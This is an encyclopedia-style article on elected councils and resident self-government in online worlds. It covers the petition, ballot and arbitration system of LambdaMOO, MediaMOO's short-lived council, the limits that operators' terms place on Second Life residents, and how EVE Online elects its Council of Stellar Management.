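# Elected player councils and resident assemblies in online virtual worlds

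## What the operator of an online world controls

A persistent online world is a simulated place that many people share over a network and that continues to exist when any one of them logs off. Buildings stay where their makers left them, and people can resume a dispute the next day. According to Stanford University's *The History of LambdaMoo*, Roy Trubshaw began MUD, the original "multi-user dungeon", at Essex University in 1979. Persistent worlds now include text worlds, combat games and three-dimensional places with no game in them. The people who regularly use a world are its residents, whether they are called players, citizens or users there. The company or group that runs its servers, code and accounts is its operator.

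Since the early 1990s, some residents of online worlds have had a formal say in how operators run them, through petitions, ballots, courts, elected councils and written constitutions. How much any of these arrangements matters depends on what the operator already controls.

### LambdaMOO, Second Life and EVE Online

LambdaMOO was a virtual world made entirely of text. Pavel Curtis, a researcher at the Xerox PARC laboratory in Palo Alto, started a test version in October 1990 and announced it to the public in February 1991. Within a year it had thousands of registered players and often more than a hundred online at peak hours, according to the history *LambdaMOO* from 50 Years of Text Games. Its setting was a sprawling mansion modelled on Curtis's own house. Players talked, fell in love and fell out there. They could also add rooms and program new objects from inside the world, and their work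 included a flyable helicopter and a whole town inside a model railway. Administrators known as wizards had full technical control of the database. LambdaMOO was still running in 2021, with about a dozen people active at any moment.

Second Life, which the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003, is graphical, whereas LambdaMOO used text. It has no goal and no end, as the University of Illinois (2007) explained to newcomers. The company provides a toolkit, and users make the buildings, clothes and vehicles themselves. Much of their activity is selling one another these creations and "land" for Linden dollars, which they can trade for US dollars on an exchange that the company runs. Linden Lab's *Second Life Skill Gaming Program Terms and Conditions* describes the land as "server space rental". The company sets the rents. In June 2026, it lowered the charge for some private regions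 and raised the price of some subscriptions, as modemworld.me's *LL Announces Second Life Fee Changes* (2026) reported.

EVE Online, also from 2003, is a spaceship game in which players mine, manufacture, trade and go to war. Large player alliances hold the regions called null sec, where the game enforces no law. The game's maker, the Icelandic company CCP Games, belonged to Pearl Abyss from 2018. It became independent again in May 2026 and took the name Fenris Creations. The Icelandic parent company averaged 167 positions in 2025 and the British subsidiary 87, according to *Fenris Creations Announces A Second Round Of Layoffs In Three Weeks* (2026) on The Nosy Gamer, a player's blog. At the end of November 2026, the company announced it would cut 25 jobs in Reykjavik.

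### Code, accounts and contract

Every operator holds three levers: the code and servers, the accounts, and the contract that users accept before they enter.

An operator who controls the code can make an act impossible instead of only forbidding it. Thieves can break a law against theft, for example, but they can't open a chest that is programmed to open only for its owner. The operator can also shut down the whole world. Curtis acknowledged this to LambdaMOO's players in December 1992, in a passage that Stanford University reproduces. He told them he could do it at any moment, since his was the finger "on the boot button", but that they had nothing to fear for the foreseeable future because only an utter fool would end so exciting an experiment. This reassured players about his intentions but left his power to shut down the world unchanged.

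Residents feel the operator's control over accounts most directly. A person can be present in the world only through an account, and their possessions, money and standing are all tied to it. An operator who closes an account therefore both expels the person and takes away what they own there.

Linden Lab's *Terms of Service* for Second Life allow the company to change or remove any feature, including what users have made, whenever it sees fit and without notice. The company owns the data on its servers. It may close an account "at any time for any reason" and owes no compensation if it does, or if it shuts down the whole service. Users keep whatever copyright they already had in their creations, but they acquire no property interest in their accounts, land or virtual money. They may make agreements with each other about the use of their content, but no such agreement can override the company's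 terms. A constitution written by residents is therefore subordinate, at least on those matters, to terms they had no part in writing.

Operators also rewrite these contracts. In 2016 CCP announced a new licence for EVE that barred players from staking game assets in games of chance run by outsiders. CCP's notice, *End User License Agreement changes coming with EVE Online* (2016), gave betting services that had broken no existing rule until 11:00 UTC on 8 November to wind down.

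### The case of Marc Bragg

Marc Bragg, a Pennsylvania lawyer, joined Second Life in 2005 and bought numerous parcels of land. He then acquired another, named Taessot, for $300. According to Bragg, whose version the law firm Duane Morris summarised, Linden Lab emailed him that he had obtained Taessot through an "exploit", a trick that takes advantage of a software flaw. The company took the parcel back and froze his account, and he lost everything else he had in it. Fortune's *Virtual worlds, real litigation* (2007) dates the seizure to April 2006 and gives Bragg's estimate of his loss as $6,000 in virtual property and about $2,000 in cash.

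Residents of an online world have only the powers inside it that the operator allows them. If every other resident of Second Life had met and voted that Bragg should keep his land, the vote alone would have changed nothing, because his title was an entry in Linden Lab's database that only the company's staff could edit. The voters would also have met on the company's servers, through accounts that the company could close. Residents can complain in public or stop paying, and a company may give way to either, but the operator still has to make the change.

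The only check on Linden Lab that Bragg found came from a government with authority over the company, and Second Life's residents had no part in it. He sued in October 2006, and Linden Lab answered that its terms obliged him to take the dispute to private arbitration in San Francisco. On 30 May 2007, in *Bragg v. Linden Research, Inc*, Judge Eduardo Robreno refused to enforce that requirement because the arbitration terms were "unconscionable", meaning too one-sided for a court to uphold. As Falzone (2007) explained in *Virtual Property, Real Litigation*, the decision concerned whether Bragg could bring his claim in court and left open who owned Taessot. Linden Lab's current terms again require arbitration.

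### Advice, binding votes and rented land

The bodies that residents have built or received fall into three kinds, according to what the operator does with its levers.

An advisory body can question the operator, argue and make recommendations, but the operator keeps control of the world and may ignore it. The best-known example is EVE Online's Council of Stellar Management (CSM), which players first elected in 2008.

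A vote is binding if the operator has promised to carry out the result or some technical arrangement forces it to. LambdaMOO relied on a promise that the wizards, its administrators, would implement any proposal that met certain legal and practical standards and won two-thirds of the vote. Such a promise leaves the operator with the same control over the world as before. A technical arrangement would be firmer, but anyone able to rewrite the code that carries out a vote could make it do something else.

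Residents can also govern themselves on land they lease from the operator like any other customer. They make their own rules and enforce them on one another with a landlord's powers, such as ejecting a visitor or ending a tenancy. The Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) grew out of a Second Life community that residents founded this way in 2004. Such a body can govern quite fully within its borders, but it has no say over the operator and lasts only as long as its lease.

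### Five tests of power

These categories describe how a body stands on paper. To find out how much power it has, one can put five questions to it:

1. Can it obtain information that the operator would otherwise keep to itself?
2. Can it propose changes, and oblige somebody to consider them?
3. Can it decide anything?
4. Does anyone carry out its decisions?
5. Can it survive the operator's displeasure?

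A body's title doesn't reliably answer any of these questions. Usenet, the network of discussion groups that began in 1980, had a voting system for creating new groups, but the votes did not bind the people who ran the machines. Nathan Schneider notes in *Governable Spaces* (2024) that some of them refused to carry groups that voters had approved. The voters therefore passed the third test but failed the fourth. Usenet groups could also have charters, which were written rules for their moderators, but the board in charge of the system stated publicly that nobody could force moderators to obey them.

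A grand title can also mislead in the other direction. The founder of OneNet, a network of dial-up bulletin boards with a constitution and a board, told Schneider how the members had voted him out of power. An advisory council, which by definition fails the third test, may still do well on the first if the operator shows it plans before the public sees them. The value of this early access depends on what the council can do with what it learns.

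The fifth test is the hardest to apply, because a body can go for years without provoking the operator. LambdaMOO's system of petitions and arbitration ran fairly smoothly at first. Stanford University records that a character called SamIAm lost access to LambdaMOO in 1994 without going through the usual dispute procedure. In 1996 the wizards announced that they were "reintroducing wizardly fiat". During the quieter periods, an observer could easily have thought that the players held their power independently of the wizards.

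### How rare representation is

Most online communities have no elected body to test. Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, begins by comparing his mother's neighbourhood garden club with an email discussion group he ran. The club has eight pages of bylaws and elected his mother president. The email group had five hundred people, but its software gave him no way to hold an election, settle a dispute or adopt even simple bylaws, and whoever had administrator privileges held the power.

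Schneider calls this pattern "implicit feudalism", a habit of software design in which all authority flows from a community's founder and administrators, while ordinary users have no direct means of changing how it runs. It is implicit because the platforms seldom profess it, and many claim to be participatory. Schneider traces it to the home computers that hosted bulletin boards from the late 1970s. The computer's owner might be legally liable for what visitors posted, and could always shut the board down. Later platforms such as Facebook kept the arrangement even though founders no longer hosted their groups on their own machines. Large platforms need unpaid moderators, and Schneider argues that unchecked authority became their reward.

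He describes what users lack using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between exit, which is leaving, and voice, which is working for change from within. He and Seth Frey divide voice into affective voice, which is complaint and persuasion, and effective voice, which produces a binding result by a known procedure, as when members vote an administrator out. Affective voice is plentiful on the internet. Under this distinction, an advisory council gives residents better organised affective voice.

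Schneider uses "feudalism" as a metaphor, allows that the practice may suit a young community, and sets aside the question of whether democratic communities work better. He also says little about multiplayer games, so his argument applies to most virtual worlds only by extension. The extension seems fair, because a company that runs every server has, if anything, more control than the owner of a bulletin board, whose dissatisfied users could set up their own.

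In *Emergence of integrated institutions in a large population of self-governing communities* (2019), Frey and Robert Sumner studied Minecraft, a building game in which, unusually, much of the shared play takes place on servers run by unpaid amateurs. Between November 2014 and November 2016, their software contacted 370,000 servers several times a day. They discarded servers that were disconnected, lasted less than a month or did not report their rules in full. They also excluded large professional servers, leaving 5,216. The median server had room for six players at once. By default, a single administrator had complete control of each server.

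Administrators of Minecraft servers make rules by installing plugins, small programs that do things like ban vandals or protect private property. Frey and Sumner counted these plugins and measured a server's success by the number of players who came back at least once a week for four weeks in a row. Only 35 per cent of administrators ever had regular players besides themselves. Servers built for more players had more governance plugins, and the link between having many rules and having many regular players was stronger on larger servers. Larger servers also relied more on rules that gave the administrator more power.

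Frey and Sumner infer from this that communities benefit from a strong administrator and that players probably prefer one. Their figures give that inference little support, because rules that empower administrators did not significantly predict success at any server size. The study does establish that thousands of these communities started under one-person rule, and that rules empowering administrators became more common as servers grew. The researchers did not count elections, so the study cannot show what share of servers gave players a vote.

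Frey and Sumner defend the administrators on the grounds that players can leave. Bad administrators lose players to better ones, and this competition may make even a tyrant behave well. Leaving is easy in Minecraft because players keep their identity when they change servers and friends can find each other again. Residents of Second Life or EVE who want a different operator must leave the world and give up their land or fleet, which stays on the operator's machines.

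## Petitions, ballots and arbitration at LambdaMOO

On 9 December 1992 Pavel Curtis, posting as his character Haakon, told LambdaMOO's players that the wizards would make no more social decisions. Until then the wizards, who were Curtis and a few other early participants, had set the rules of conduct, judged quarrels and decided each player's "quota", the disk space available for building. Occasionally they destroyed the character of a player who would not behave. Jennifer Mnookin, then a doctoral student at MIT, quotes the announcement at length in *Virtual(ly) Law* (1996), a study of LambdaMOO's legal system that Peter Ludlow reprinted in *Crypto Anarchy, Cyberstates, and Pirate Utopias*.

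Curtis gave growth as the reason. More than 800 people a week were connecting, from almost 30 countries, and the wizards could no longer keep the peace among them. He compared the wizards to mother birds still disciplining chicks that had left the nest. In future they would act as systems programmers, keeping the database running, improving it and preventing anyone else from gaining wizard powers. The players would have to handle discipline and settle disputes themselves, whether or not they wanted to.

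Curtis gave them no means of doing this, as LambdaMOO had no court, council or vote, and only a wizard could expel anyone. Charles Stivale, an academic and LambdaMOO resident whose essay on its politics appears in the same collection, reports that Curtis later admitted the change had made hassles on the site more annoying.

### The Bungle case

The first serious test came less than four months later. On a Monday evening at the end of March 1993, a character called Mr. Bungle entered the living room, usually the mansion's most crowded room, with a voodoo doll, a program that printed text attributing actions to other people's characters. Bungle's user, a young man connecting from New York University, used it to write scenes of sexual violence in which those characters were forced to take part. The main victims were legba and Starsinger. Other players threw Bungle out of the room, but the doll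 still worked at a distance, and he carried on until a veteran player called Zippy shut him in a programmed cage. Julian Dibbell, a journalist and player, told the story in *A Rape in Cyberspace* (The Village Voice, 1993). The woman who played legba told him months later that she had cried as she typed her public complaint.

Two days after the attack, legba asked for Bungle to be "toaded". On some older MUDs this command turned a character into a toad, but at LambdaMOO it deleted both the character and the account. About fifty players backed the request within a day, and a dozen or so opposed it. But only wizards could use the command. They had promised to act in social matters only when the community as a whole directed them to, and nobody could say how it would do so.

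The argument about Bungle therefore became an argument about government. Some players said it would be unfair to punish him because no rule forbade what he had done, and they wanted rules, courts and elected officials. Others wanted the wizards to rule again. A third group thought software was the answer, since anyone could type @gag to stop seeing another player's words. Dibbell points out that gagging Bungle would have hidden the text from the victims while everyone else in the living room went on reading it.

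On the evening of 1 April, around thirty players met in one room to settle the matter. They talked for almost three hours, partly with Bungle himself, and gradually left without reaching a decision. JoeFeedback, a wizard who had said little, did not want to bring back wizard rule. With no procedure to follow, he could either act alone or do nothing, and shortly before ten o'clock he deleted Bungle.

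Dibbell later described the decision a little differently. In a public discussion in May 1994, included in the MIT Communications Forum's *Democracy in Cyberspace* (1994), he said that the wizard believed he had seen a consensus. He also acknowledged that at most a hundred of about 1,500 regular participants had joined the debate, and that it was "a bit bogus" to treat them as the whole community.

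When Curtis returned from a business trip, he spent most of a day reading the arguments, then announced that he would build a system of petitions and ballots whose results would bind the wizards. Some anarchist players complained that he was imposing universal suffrage by decree. Meanwhile, Bungle's user had obtained a new Internet account and returned as a character called Dr. Jest. One of the first petitions under the new system asked for Dr. Jest's removal. It quickly gathered 52 signatures but had not reached a vote by the end of 1993.

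### How a petition became law

Mnookin describes the procedure as it stood early in 1996. Any player whose character was at least thirty days old and not a guest could start a petition. The petition could request any change that needed technical work to reach a social goal, such as an escape-proof jail, a new way of creating characters or a different petition system. The software opened a mailing list for each petition so that everyone could argue about it. Players could sign because they supported the proposal or because they thought it deserved a vote, but they had to scroll through the whole text first.

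With ten signatures, the author could submit the petition to the wizards for vetting, their check on whether it could go to a vote. The wizard who took it up had five criteria to apply:

1. The subject had to be appropriate for a petition.
2. The text had to be precise enough for the wizard to understand how to implement it.
3. The change had to be technically feasible.
4. It had to be unlikely to endanger the functioning of LambdaMOO.
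5. It had to be unlikely to conflict with real-world laws or regulations.

Wizards could not refuse a petition merely because they thought it unwise. A wizard who turned one down explained why on the petition's mailing list, and the author could revise the text and try again. This could happen several times before the wizard agreed or the author gave up. The wizards also wrote notes on how they would implement each proposal, so voters could see, at least roughly, what the code would do.

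A vetted petition needed enough further signatures to become a ballot, and it expired if it did not get them in time. Mnookin gives the threshold as 5 per cent of the average number of votes on all ballots, which would be about fifty signatures with around a thousand people voting. The threshold seems to have been higher in the early years, which would explain why 52 signatures did not bring Dr. Jest's case to a vote. In 1994 Amy Bruckman, an MIT researcher, told the MIT Communications Forum that a petition needed 177 signatures, in a community of 8,000.

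Voting lasted two weeks, during which players could change their votes as often as they liked. Nobody could see the split between yes and no until voting closed, which discouraged tactical voting. A proposal passed if it won at least two yes votes for every no. Abstentions evidently did not affect the result, because a 1996 ballot passed by 321 to 111 with 272 abstentions, even though fewer than half of the participants voted yes. After a proposal passed, a wizard wrote or installed the code.

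A ballot on virtual rape failed in the spring of 1994, which shows how demanding the two-to-one rule was. A character named Nancy proposed toading as the recommended punishment for players found to have committed it. Since everything at LambdaMOO consisted of typed words, Nancy had to define which words counted as actions. The proposal treated text that showed a character doing something as an "act", and text that read as quotation or ordinary writing as "speech", which it generally exempted. Players argued over whether this distinction made sense. Stivale voted against the measure because he thought it did not separate abuse from playfulness clearly enough.

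The vote was 541 in favour and 379 against, with 167 abstentions. Nancy's side won nearly 59 per cent of the yes and no votes, but it needed 758 supporters to outweigh 379 opponents and would have fallen short even if every abstainer had voted yes. Without winning over abstainers or attracting new voters, it would have had to convert 73 opponents.

### What the voters passed and refused

By 1 February 1996 the voters had approved 44 ballots. Several gave players practical tools. For example, experienced players could eject a misbehaving guest for an hour, and anyone could ban a player they disliked from their own rooms and objects. Other ballots changed how players obtained quota or tried to limit population growth. One forbade petition authors to promise special treatment in exchange for signatures. Voters also affirmed in a referendum that the petition system itself was legitimate.

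On most ballots, only about a fifth of the eligible players who logged on during the voting period cast a vote. In March 1994 there were 21 active petitions and one open ballot, with hundreds of messages attached to them. Bruckman told the MIT Communications Forum that she had no time to read them all and did not want to hand power to people who had the time.

At that date, by her account, collecting the signatures was the hard part, and voters approved almost everything that reached them. More ambitious proposals did worse. Mnookin gives the counts for four ballots that failed:

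| Proposal | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes as a share of yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toading as the recommended penalty for virtual rape | 541 | 379 | 167 | 58.8% |
| Freedom of speech as a basic right | 269 | 337 | not given | 44.4% |
| Settling disputes with toy bats instead of arbitration | 345 | 376 | 268 | 47.9% |
| A mocking label for players who submitted political petitions | 304 | 404 | 253 | 42.9% |

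The last two were jokes with a purpose. Under the toy-bat scheme, players who opted out of arbitration could hit one another with virtual plastic bats, and anyone who took enough hits would lose access for 24 hours. Its supporters were protesting against what they saw as an invasion of lawyers and red tape. Mnookin calls them "resisters", people who thought of LambdaMOO as a game and wanted less law or none. The opposing "formalizers" wanted clearer rights and stronger courts. Many of them valued law as a symbol as well as for its practical uses, because having a supreme court suggested that LambdaMOO was more than a game.

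In the spring of 1995 the formalizers put forward their most important ballot, which proposed an elected Judicial Review Board. The board would have interpreted LambdaMOO's laws and heard complaints that other official bodies had broken their own procedures. It could also have reviewed a wizard's decision to vet a petition and the way a wizard had turned a ballot into code. Players could have brought a case if they had a direct interest in it or had collected fifteen signatures. The proposal received more votes for than against but missed the two-thirds it needed, as did a bill of rights.

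None of the resisters' ballots won even a simple majority, but the resisters needed just over a third of the vote to block the formalizers. Players who disagreed about nearly everything else thought the existing arrangements were bad, but the two-to-one rule kept them in place. Curtis had introduced the rule along with the rest of the system, and a petition to change it would also have needed two-thirds of the vote.

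### How arbitration worked

Arbitration, in which volunteer players judged disputes between other players, began as a petition and was one of the first measures voters approved. Anyone who had belonged to LambdaMOO for at least four months could volunteer as an arbitrator. In principle the system bound everyone, including wizards, but Mnookin notes that many players doubted this.

A case began when one player opened a dispute against another. The complainant had to have suffered an actual injury, a term arbitrators interpreted broadly, and could pursue only one person at a time. The two sides chose an arbitrator from the volunteers for the case, or received one at random if they could not agree. The software then set up a public mailing list, where any resident could comment on the facts, the procedure or the arbitrator's competence. The arbitrator heard both sides, gathered information and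 posted a decision.

An arbitrator could penalize a player by cutting their quota, destroying their objects, restricting their powers, ordering community service, or banishing them temporarily or permanently. Most of these penalties required a wizard to carry them out, and the wizards said they were bound to do so. Arbitrators could not impose penalties outside LambdaMOO, infringe the rights of third parties, or make new law, and their decisions did not set precedents.

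The losing party had no right of appeal, but the other arbitrators reviewed every decision. They overturned a decision if at least five of them voted against it and those votes outnumbered the votes in favor. The original arbitrator then tried again, or a new one took over.

In *Abraxas v. lucifuge2* the accused had insulted people and used commands that moved their characters, without permission, to places such as "Hell" and "the cinder pile". The person behind lucifuge2 had already received several punishments, under other names, for much the same thing. Almost everyone agreed the behaviour was obnoxious, but some thought severe punishment was excessive when victims could block him with @gag or @refuse. One victim told the arbitrator that gagging was no protection, because he could then make her look foolish in front of her friends without her seeing it. Other players blamed the programmers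 who had made such commands available.

The arbitrator first proposed revealing the computer site lucifuge2 connected from, but changed the penalty after hearing the discussion on the mailing list. Lucifuge2 instead spent two months in a "time out", a restricted status that one player invented for the case and named after the way a day-care centre dealt with unruly children. He could still talk and open a dispute if somebody harassed him, but he lost nearly all his other commands, including the ability to gag people.

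In *Basshead v. lucifuge*, a separate case against the same person, the arbitrator issued careful, formal rulings, hoping to put the process beyond criticism. Her colleagues overturned her first decision anyway, and the penalty rose from temporary banishment to permanent expulsion.

Arbitration could be quick. Bruckman told the MIT Communications Forum about a man who had sent an obscene message to every character who presented as female, including hers. Within about three days, a neutral player had heard both sides and suspended the man's right to program for three months. The Bungle case, a year earlier, had taken about as long and ended with a wizard acting on his own authority.

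The system dealt with individual offenders better than it settled the questions their cases raised. In *Margeaux v. Yib*, Yib kept the list of landing places that LambdaMOO's aircraft relied on, and refused to include Margeaux's helicopter pad because it was made of Swiss cheese and attached to the second floor of a house. Margeaux argued that the list had become a public utility. They compromised, and Yib published her criteria and changed the code so that owners could land on their own pads even if these were not listed. The arbitrator had no authority to decide when a private creation became public property, so other players could start the same argument again. Disputes over sexual harassment reopened in the same way. Voters had approved a paragraph saying that harassment might lead to expulsion, but nobody had the authority to say whether it was a law or advice on manners.

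Much also depended on whether the arbitrator followed the procedure. SamIAm's suspension in 1994 gained a reputation for bypassing it, although the case did go before an arbitrator. According to Stivale, a character called gru brought the complaint on behalf of people who stayed anonymous, and the arbitrator never published the charges. One accuser also contacted the administrator of the computer system SamIAm's user relied on. The user had to stop visiting MOOs to keep the Internet access he needed for a work project, and the arbitrator suspended SamIAm for six months in his absence.

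Stivale admits that he was close to SamIAm's user. A LambdaMOO wizard, Seth Rich, denied that the proceedings had been secret and said that gru had acted alone. Stivale answers that the public record of the dispute, unlike those of earlier cases, contains no specific charges from the arbitrator. If he is right, the case lacked the openness that the system's main safeguards depended on, because residents and the other arbitrators could not properly judge a ruling on charges they had not seen.

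In January 1995 a new character called Tchinek, who claimed to represent a group of people, exposed a different weakness. The software would not assign a case to an arbitrator who had been in a dispute with one of the parties. Tchinek therefore opened and quickly withdrew a dispute against every arbitrator, which threatened to leave nobody eligible to judge any complaint against Tchinek. The wizards changed the software immediately, and in April the voters passed a ballot to close such loopholes.

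### The announcement of May 1996

On 16 May 1996 the wizards posted a message, "LambdaMOO Takes Another Direction", which Stivale reprints as an appendix. They wrote that the 1992 policy had been "an impossible ideal" because the line between technical and social decisions was unclear and always would be. They said they had inevitably made social decisions since then, and each time players had harassed them more than they were now willing to bear. In future they would make such decisions openly.

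The wizards gave themselves the power to veto or reinterpret any clause of a ballot that voters had passed. They could now refuse to vet a petition for reasons outside the five criteria, or change the criteria. They could also veto arbitrators' decisions, and would no longer try to justify everything they did.

Petitions, ballots and arbitration remained for the time being. The wizards said that they still wanted players to have a voice, and invited them to devise better institutions that would reduce the need for wizards to intervene. They ruled out electing wizards whom Curtis did not trust and letting a machine run code with wizard powers without human supervision. They explained that LambdaMOO ran on one computer at one site, and that somebody would be legally responsible for how people used it.

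Any eligible voter could also start a petition, with wording fixed in advance, to shut LambdaMOO down. If it reached a ballot and at least as many people voted yes as no, the wizards would close LambdaMOO after eight weeks. Because a tie was enough, abolishing LambdaMOO was easier than amending its rules.

One player called the day "black Thursday", while others thought the wizards had only admitted what everybody knew. The next day somebody proposed a petition declaring that the population consented to the new policy. An opponent compared this to consenting to the sunrise, but the petition passed by 321 votes to 111, with 272 abstentions. Mnookin suggests that some voters saw no point in opposing the inevitable, some preferred rule by wizards, and many were tired. The months of deadlock had been full of personal attacks, and some players had used petitions to try to banish their enemies.

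The vote is weak evidence of consent, because a defeat would not have taken any power away from the wizards. The shutdown ballot of March 1997 offered a real but drastic choice. It drew the largest turnout in LambdaMOO's history, with 1,406 people voting to keep the MOO open, 95 voting to close it and 68 abstaining. Nobody could tell from this how many of the 1,406 liked the wizards' policy and how many put up with it to avoid losing their friends and work.

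Players brought fewer disputes after the announcement, and some said they could now take a complaint to a sympathetic wizard instead. A year later, no major new institution had replaced the old ones. In January 1999, after Tchinek had accused people of a conflict of interest, one wizard toaded Tchinek without a vote or hearing. Stivale compares this with the deletion of Bungle nearly six years earlier, but JoeFeedback deleted Bungle before LambdaMOO had the procedure for expelling players that existed by 1999.

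### Who was in charge before 1996

The wizards said they had tried to stay out of social affairs and found that they could not. Many residents thought the wizards had been involved all along. One wrote that the new policy only removed "the suspension-of-disbelief clause" under which everyone had been talking.

Vetting supports the residents' view. Wizards vetted proposals before the vote, so a wizard's refusal kept a proposal off the ballot. The formalizers' most ambitious plan combined a bill of rights, a list of citizens' duties and a legislature open to anyone who wanted to join. They discussed it for more than a year, but it never reached a ballot because the wizards considered some of its details too unclear to implement. That objection fell within the second criterion, but it was hard for a plan to redesign the whole government to overcome, and the wizards alone decided when the text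 was clear enough.

The wizards also had influence after a vote because, as Mnookin points out, whoever turns a text into code has to interpret it and so helps decide what it means. Curtis appointed the wizards, and the players had no procedure for holding them to account.

Yet the wizards do not seem to have used vetting simply to protect themselves. They allowed a vote on the Judicial Review Board, which would have let elected players overrule them on both vetting and coding, but the voters did not give it a large enough majority. At least one wizard, Nosredna, also took a complaint to arbitration. A player had been creating and destroying hundreds of objects to get the one numbered 93939, which he thought magical, and was using up a shared supply of numbers. He temporarily lost some programming powers as a result. Mnookin does not count the petitions that wizards refused, so her study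 cannot show how often they stretched the criteria.

The wizards were right that the line between technical and social decisions was blurred. They refused to vet a proposal to let players settle disputes by a game of Scrabble, because two friends could have invented a quarrel and agreed that the winner would receive more quota. Quota was disk space, a technical matter, but it was also the main form of wealth at LambdaMOO, and the players had their own body for distributing it. When the wizards closed Tchinek's loophole, they were repairing software but also deciding that a particular person could stand trial. Even rewording a help page required somebody to alter the database.

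Someone other than the wizards could have decided whether an unclear case was technical or social, and the Judicial Review Board would have been able to do so for vetting and coding. The wizards' point about legal responsibility is a good reason to keep control of the machine in trusted hands, but it does not explain why they should stop giving reasons for their decisions. Harassment explains that better, because each justification gave their critics something new to attack.

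The residents' view also leaves out a safeguard they lost in May 1996. Until then, a player whose petition the wizards refused could cite five published criteria and an express ban on judging its merits. No one could force the wizards to follow these rules, but everyone could see whether they did. After May 1996, the wizards no longer promised to follow them. By the five tests of power, the players had been able to decide things and usually have their decisions carried out, but only until the operator lost patience.

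### MediaMOO's council

Bruckman tried a different form of government in MediaMOO, a professional community for media researchers that she opened at MIT in January 1993. Applicants had to describe their research, and members used their real names. By May 1994 it had about 1,000 members in 24 countries. Its first official event was a forum on democracy, but only a few people came and nothing resulted. Interest grew when Bruckman rejected some applicants who had friends among the members, and those friends wanted to know who had made the decision.

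She had concluded from LambdaMOO's direct democracy that voting on everything gave too much power to people with time to spare, so she chose representation. In November 1993 MediaMOO began electing a council, which had six members by the following spring. Voting was continuous, with no election day, and anyone with the support of fifteen voters held a seat. Candidates accepted the nomination by voting for themselves. A council member's support could in principle change at any time, whereas a LambdaMOO ballot decided one proposal and then closed.

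At the MIT Communications Forum in May 1994, Bruckman was pleased with the council. It had decided to work by consensus, although she had expected it to vote. Two members had to agree before MediaMOO rejected an applicant, but once council members had read the applications, they were stricter than she had been. They also abolished anonymity for guests, which she said she would not have dared to do. Alan Wexelblatt, an audience member, objected that the council would consist of the people who had time to read and write petitions. Bruckman replied that she tried to make membership an honour so that thoughtful people would take part, and that she would have liked to pay them.

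Less than two years later she called it a failure. In MIT's *Virtue and Virtuality* (1996), the proceedings of a conference held that April, she blamed her initial decision to let the council define its own duties and the extent of its authority. The result was a year of increasingly bitter arguments over matters she considered trivial, with no real benefit to the community. MediaMOO's councillors did not know what they were entitled to decide, whereas LambdaMOO's players had fought over whether to change a detailed set of rules.

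Some of the people who had accused SamIAm at LambdaMOO also sat on MediaMOO's council, and in the summer of 1994 the council moved to exclude him there too. According to Stivale, Bruckman accepted the decision at first, even though the council had no specific authority to advise on such matters. She then opened a public discussion, in which people questioned both the evidence and the councillors' impartiality, and she readmitted him. Her intervention may well have been fairer to SamIAm than the council's decision, but it also established that she had the final say. The council dissolved itself late that summer, and Bruckman went back to running MediaMOO with a few technical assistants.

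## How EVE Online elects its council

MediaMOO's council lasted less than a year, but EVE Online's Council of Stellar Management (CSM) began its twenty-first term in November 2026. CSM members tell the developer, CCP, what players think and comment on planned changes. Since the first election in 2008, CCP has changed the term length, the number of seats and the voting method. Most arguments about these rules concern the null sec alliances, some of which can persuade the holders of thousands of accounts to vote the same way.

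### Who may stand

Almost any adult player can run. CCP Games' *CSM 20* (2025) required applicants to be at least 18, to have an account more than 60 days old, and to start a forum thread describing their experience and plans. Because members sign a non-disclosure agreement, applicants also had to send the company a copy of their passport or identity card. They had to let CCP publish their country of origin. If a well-known player applied under an obscure second character, CCP could make them run under the familiar name.

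The company also checks each applicant's disciplinary record and may reject anyone who has broken its terms. According to CCP Games' *CSM8*, in 2013 it reserved the right to refuse a candidate for "extra-ordinary reasons", which it promised to publish. GameSkinny's *Countdown to EVE Online Fanfest* reported that one candidate lost their place in that year's election after a podcast interview revealed their extreme right-wing views. Like the LambdaMOO wizards who vetted petitions, CCP can remove a choice before anyone votes on it.

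Since 2020, council members who have served three years have had to sit out one year before standing again. CCP Games wanted newcomers on the council without permanently excluding people who enjoyed the work. The limit kept Brisc Rubal and Kenneth Feld out of the 2023 election, and Feld won a seat again in 2024.

These conditions exclude few people. The player and blogger wilhelm2451 called them an "extremely low bar" in *The Road to CSM21* (2026), when the company announced 54 candidates for the 2026 election. One candidate dropped out before voting began.

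### One vote for each subscribed account

Only candidates have to prove who they are. In 2025 CCP Games gave a vote to every account that was at least 60 days old and had Omega status, which comes with a paid subscription. People with free "Alpha" accounts can stand for the council but cannot vote. *Timeline for CSM 14 Election*, a guide to the 2019 contest, explains that anyone could otherwise rig the result by creating free accounts in bulk.

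Players get one vote for each account they pay for. Having several accounts is common in EVE, where players may use two or more characters at once. In *Friday EVE Online Bullet Points about the Next Expansion, CSM21 Voting*, wilhelm2451 (2026) mentions having two active accounts and says that anyone with a capital ship, one of the game's largest vessels, needs a second account. Former council member Robert Woodhead, writing as his character Trebor Daehdoow (2014), told players to vote "Early and Often" because each of their paying accounts counted.

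EVE characters gain skill points over time, and since 2016 owners have been able to extract and sell these points. In an analysis of the 2017 election, Imperium News described "farms" of subscribed accounts that could vote even though they existed only to produce skill points. Among accounts created in the calendar year before each election, the number that voted rose 58 per cent, from 3,162 in 2016 to 5,004 in 2017. Some of these belonged to real newcomers, since the game had just introduced free play, and the figures don't distinguish them from veterans' extra accounts. Imperium News thought the farms mainly helped large, old alliances, which have the most veterans.

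Voting by subscription is easy to administer. To give each person one vote, CCP would have to check the identities of tens of thousands of players, whereas it now checks only those of a few dozen candidates. But one person can hold several subscriptions, and nobody outside the company can tell how many people are behind the votes.

### From one name to a ranked list

Until 2012 each account voted for one candidate, and the candidates with the most votes won seats. This method, called plurality voting, wasted many votes. CCP Games' *CSM 7* reports that in 2012 The Mittani, leader of the null sec alliance Goonswarm, received 10,058 votes, while Darius III won the fourteenth and last seat with 1,282. Almost 8,800 of The Mittani's supporters could have voted for someone else and he would still have won a seat. Another 14,813 accounts, a quarter of the total, voted for candidates who lost.

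That September, Trebor Daehdoow (2012), in *Call For Discussion*, asked players on the council's behalf to consider a new system. He wanted to reduce these losses and to reduce, but not eliminate, the advantage of highly organised blocs. He wrote that one bloc's exit polling was so sophisticated that it could have divided its votes and taken three of the top seven places. If he meant The Mittani's supporters, the vote totals support this claim, because three candidates with a third of those votes each would have come third, fourth and fifth.

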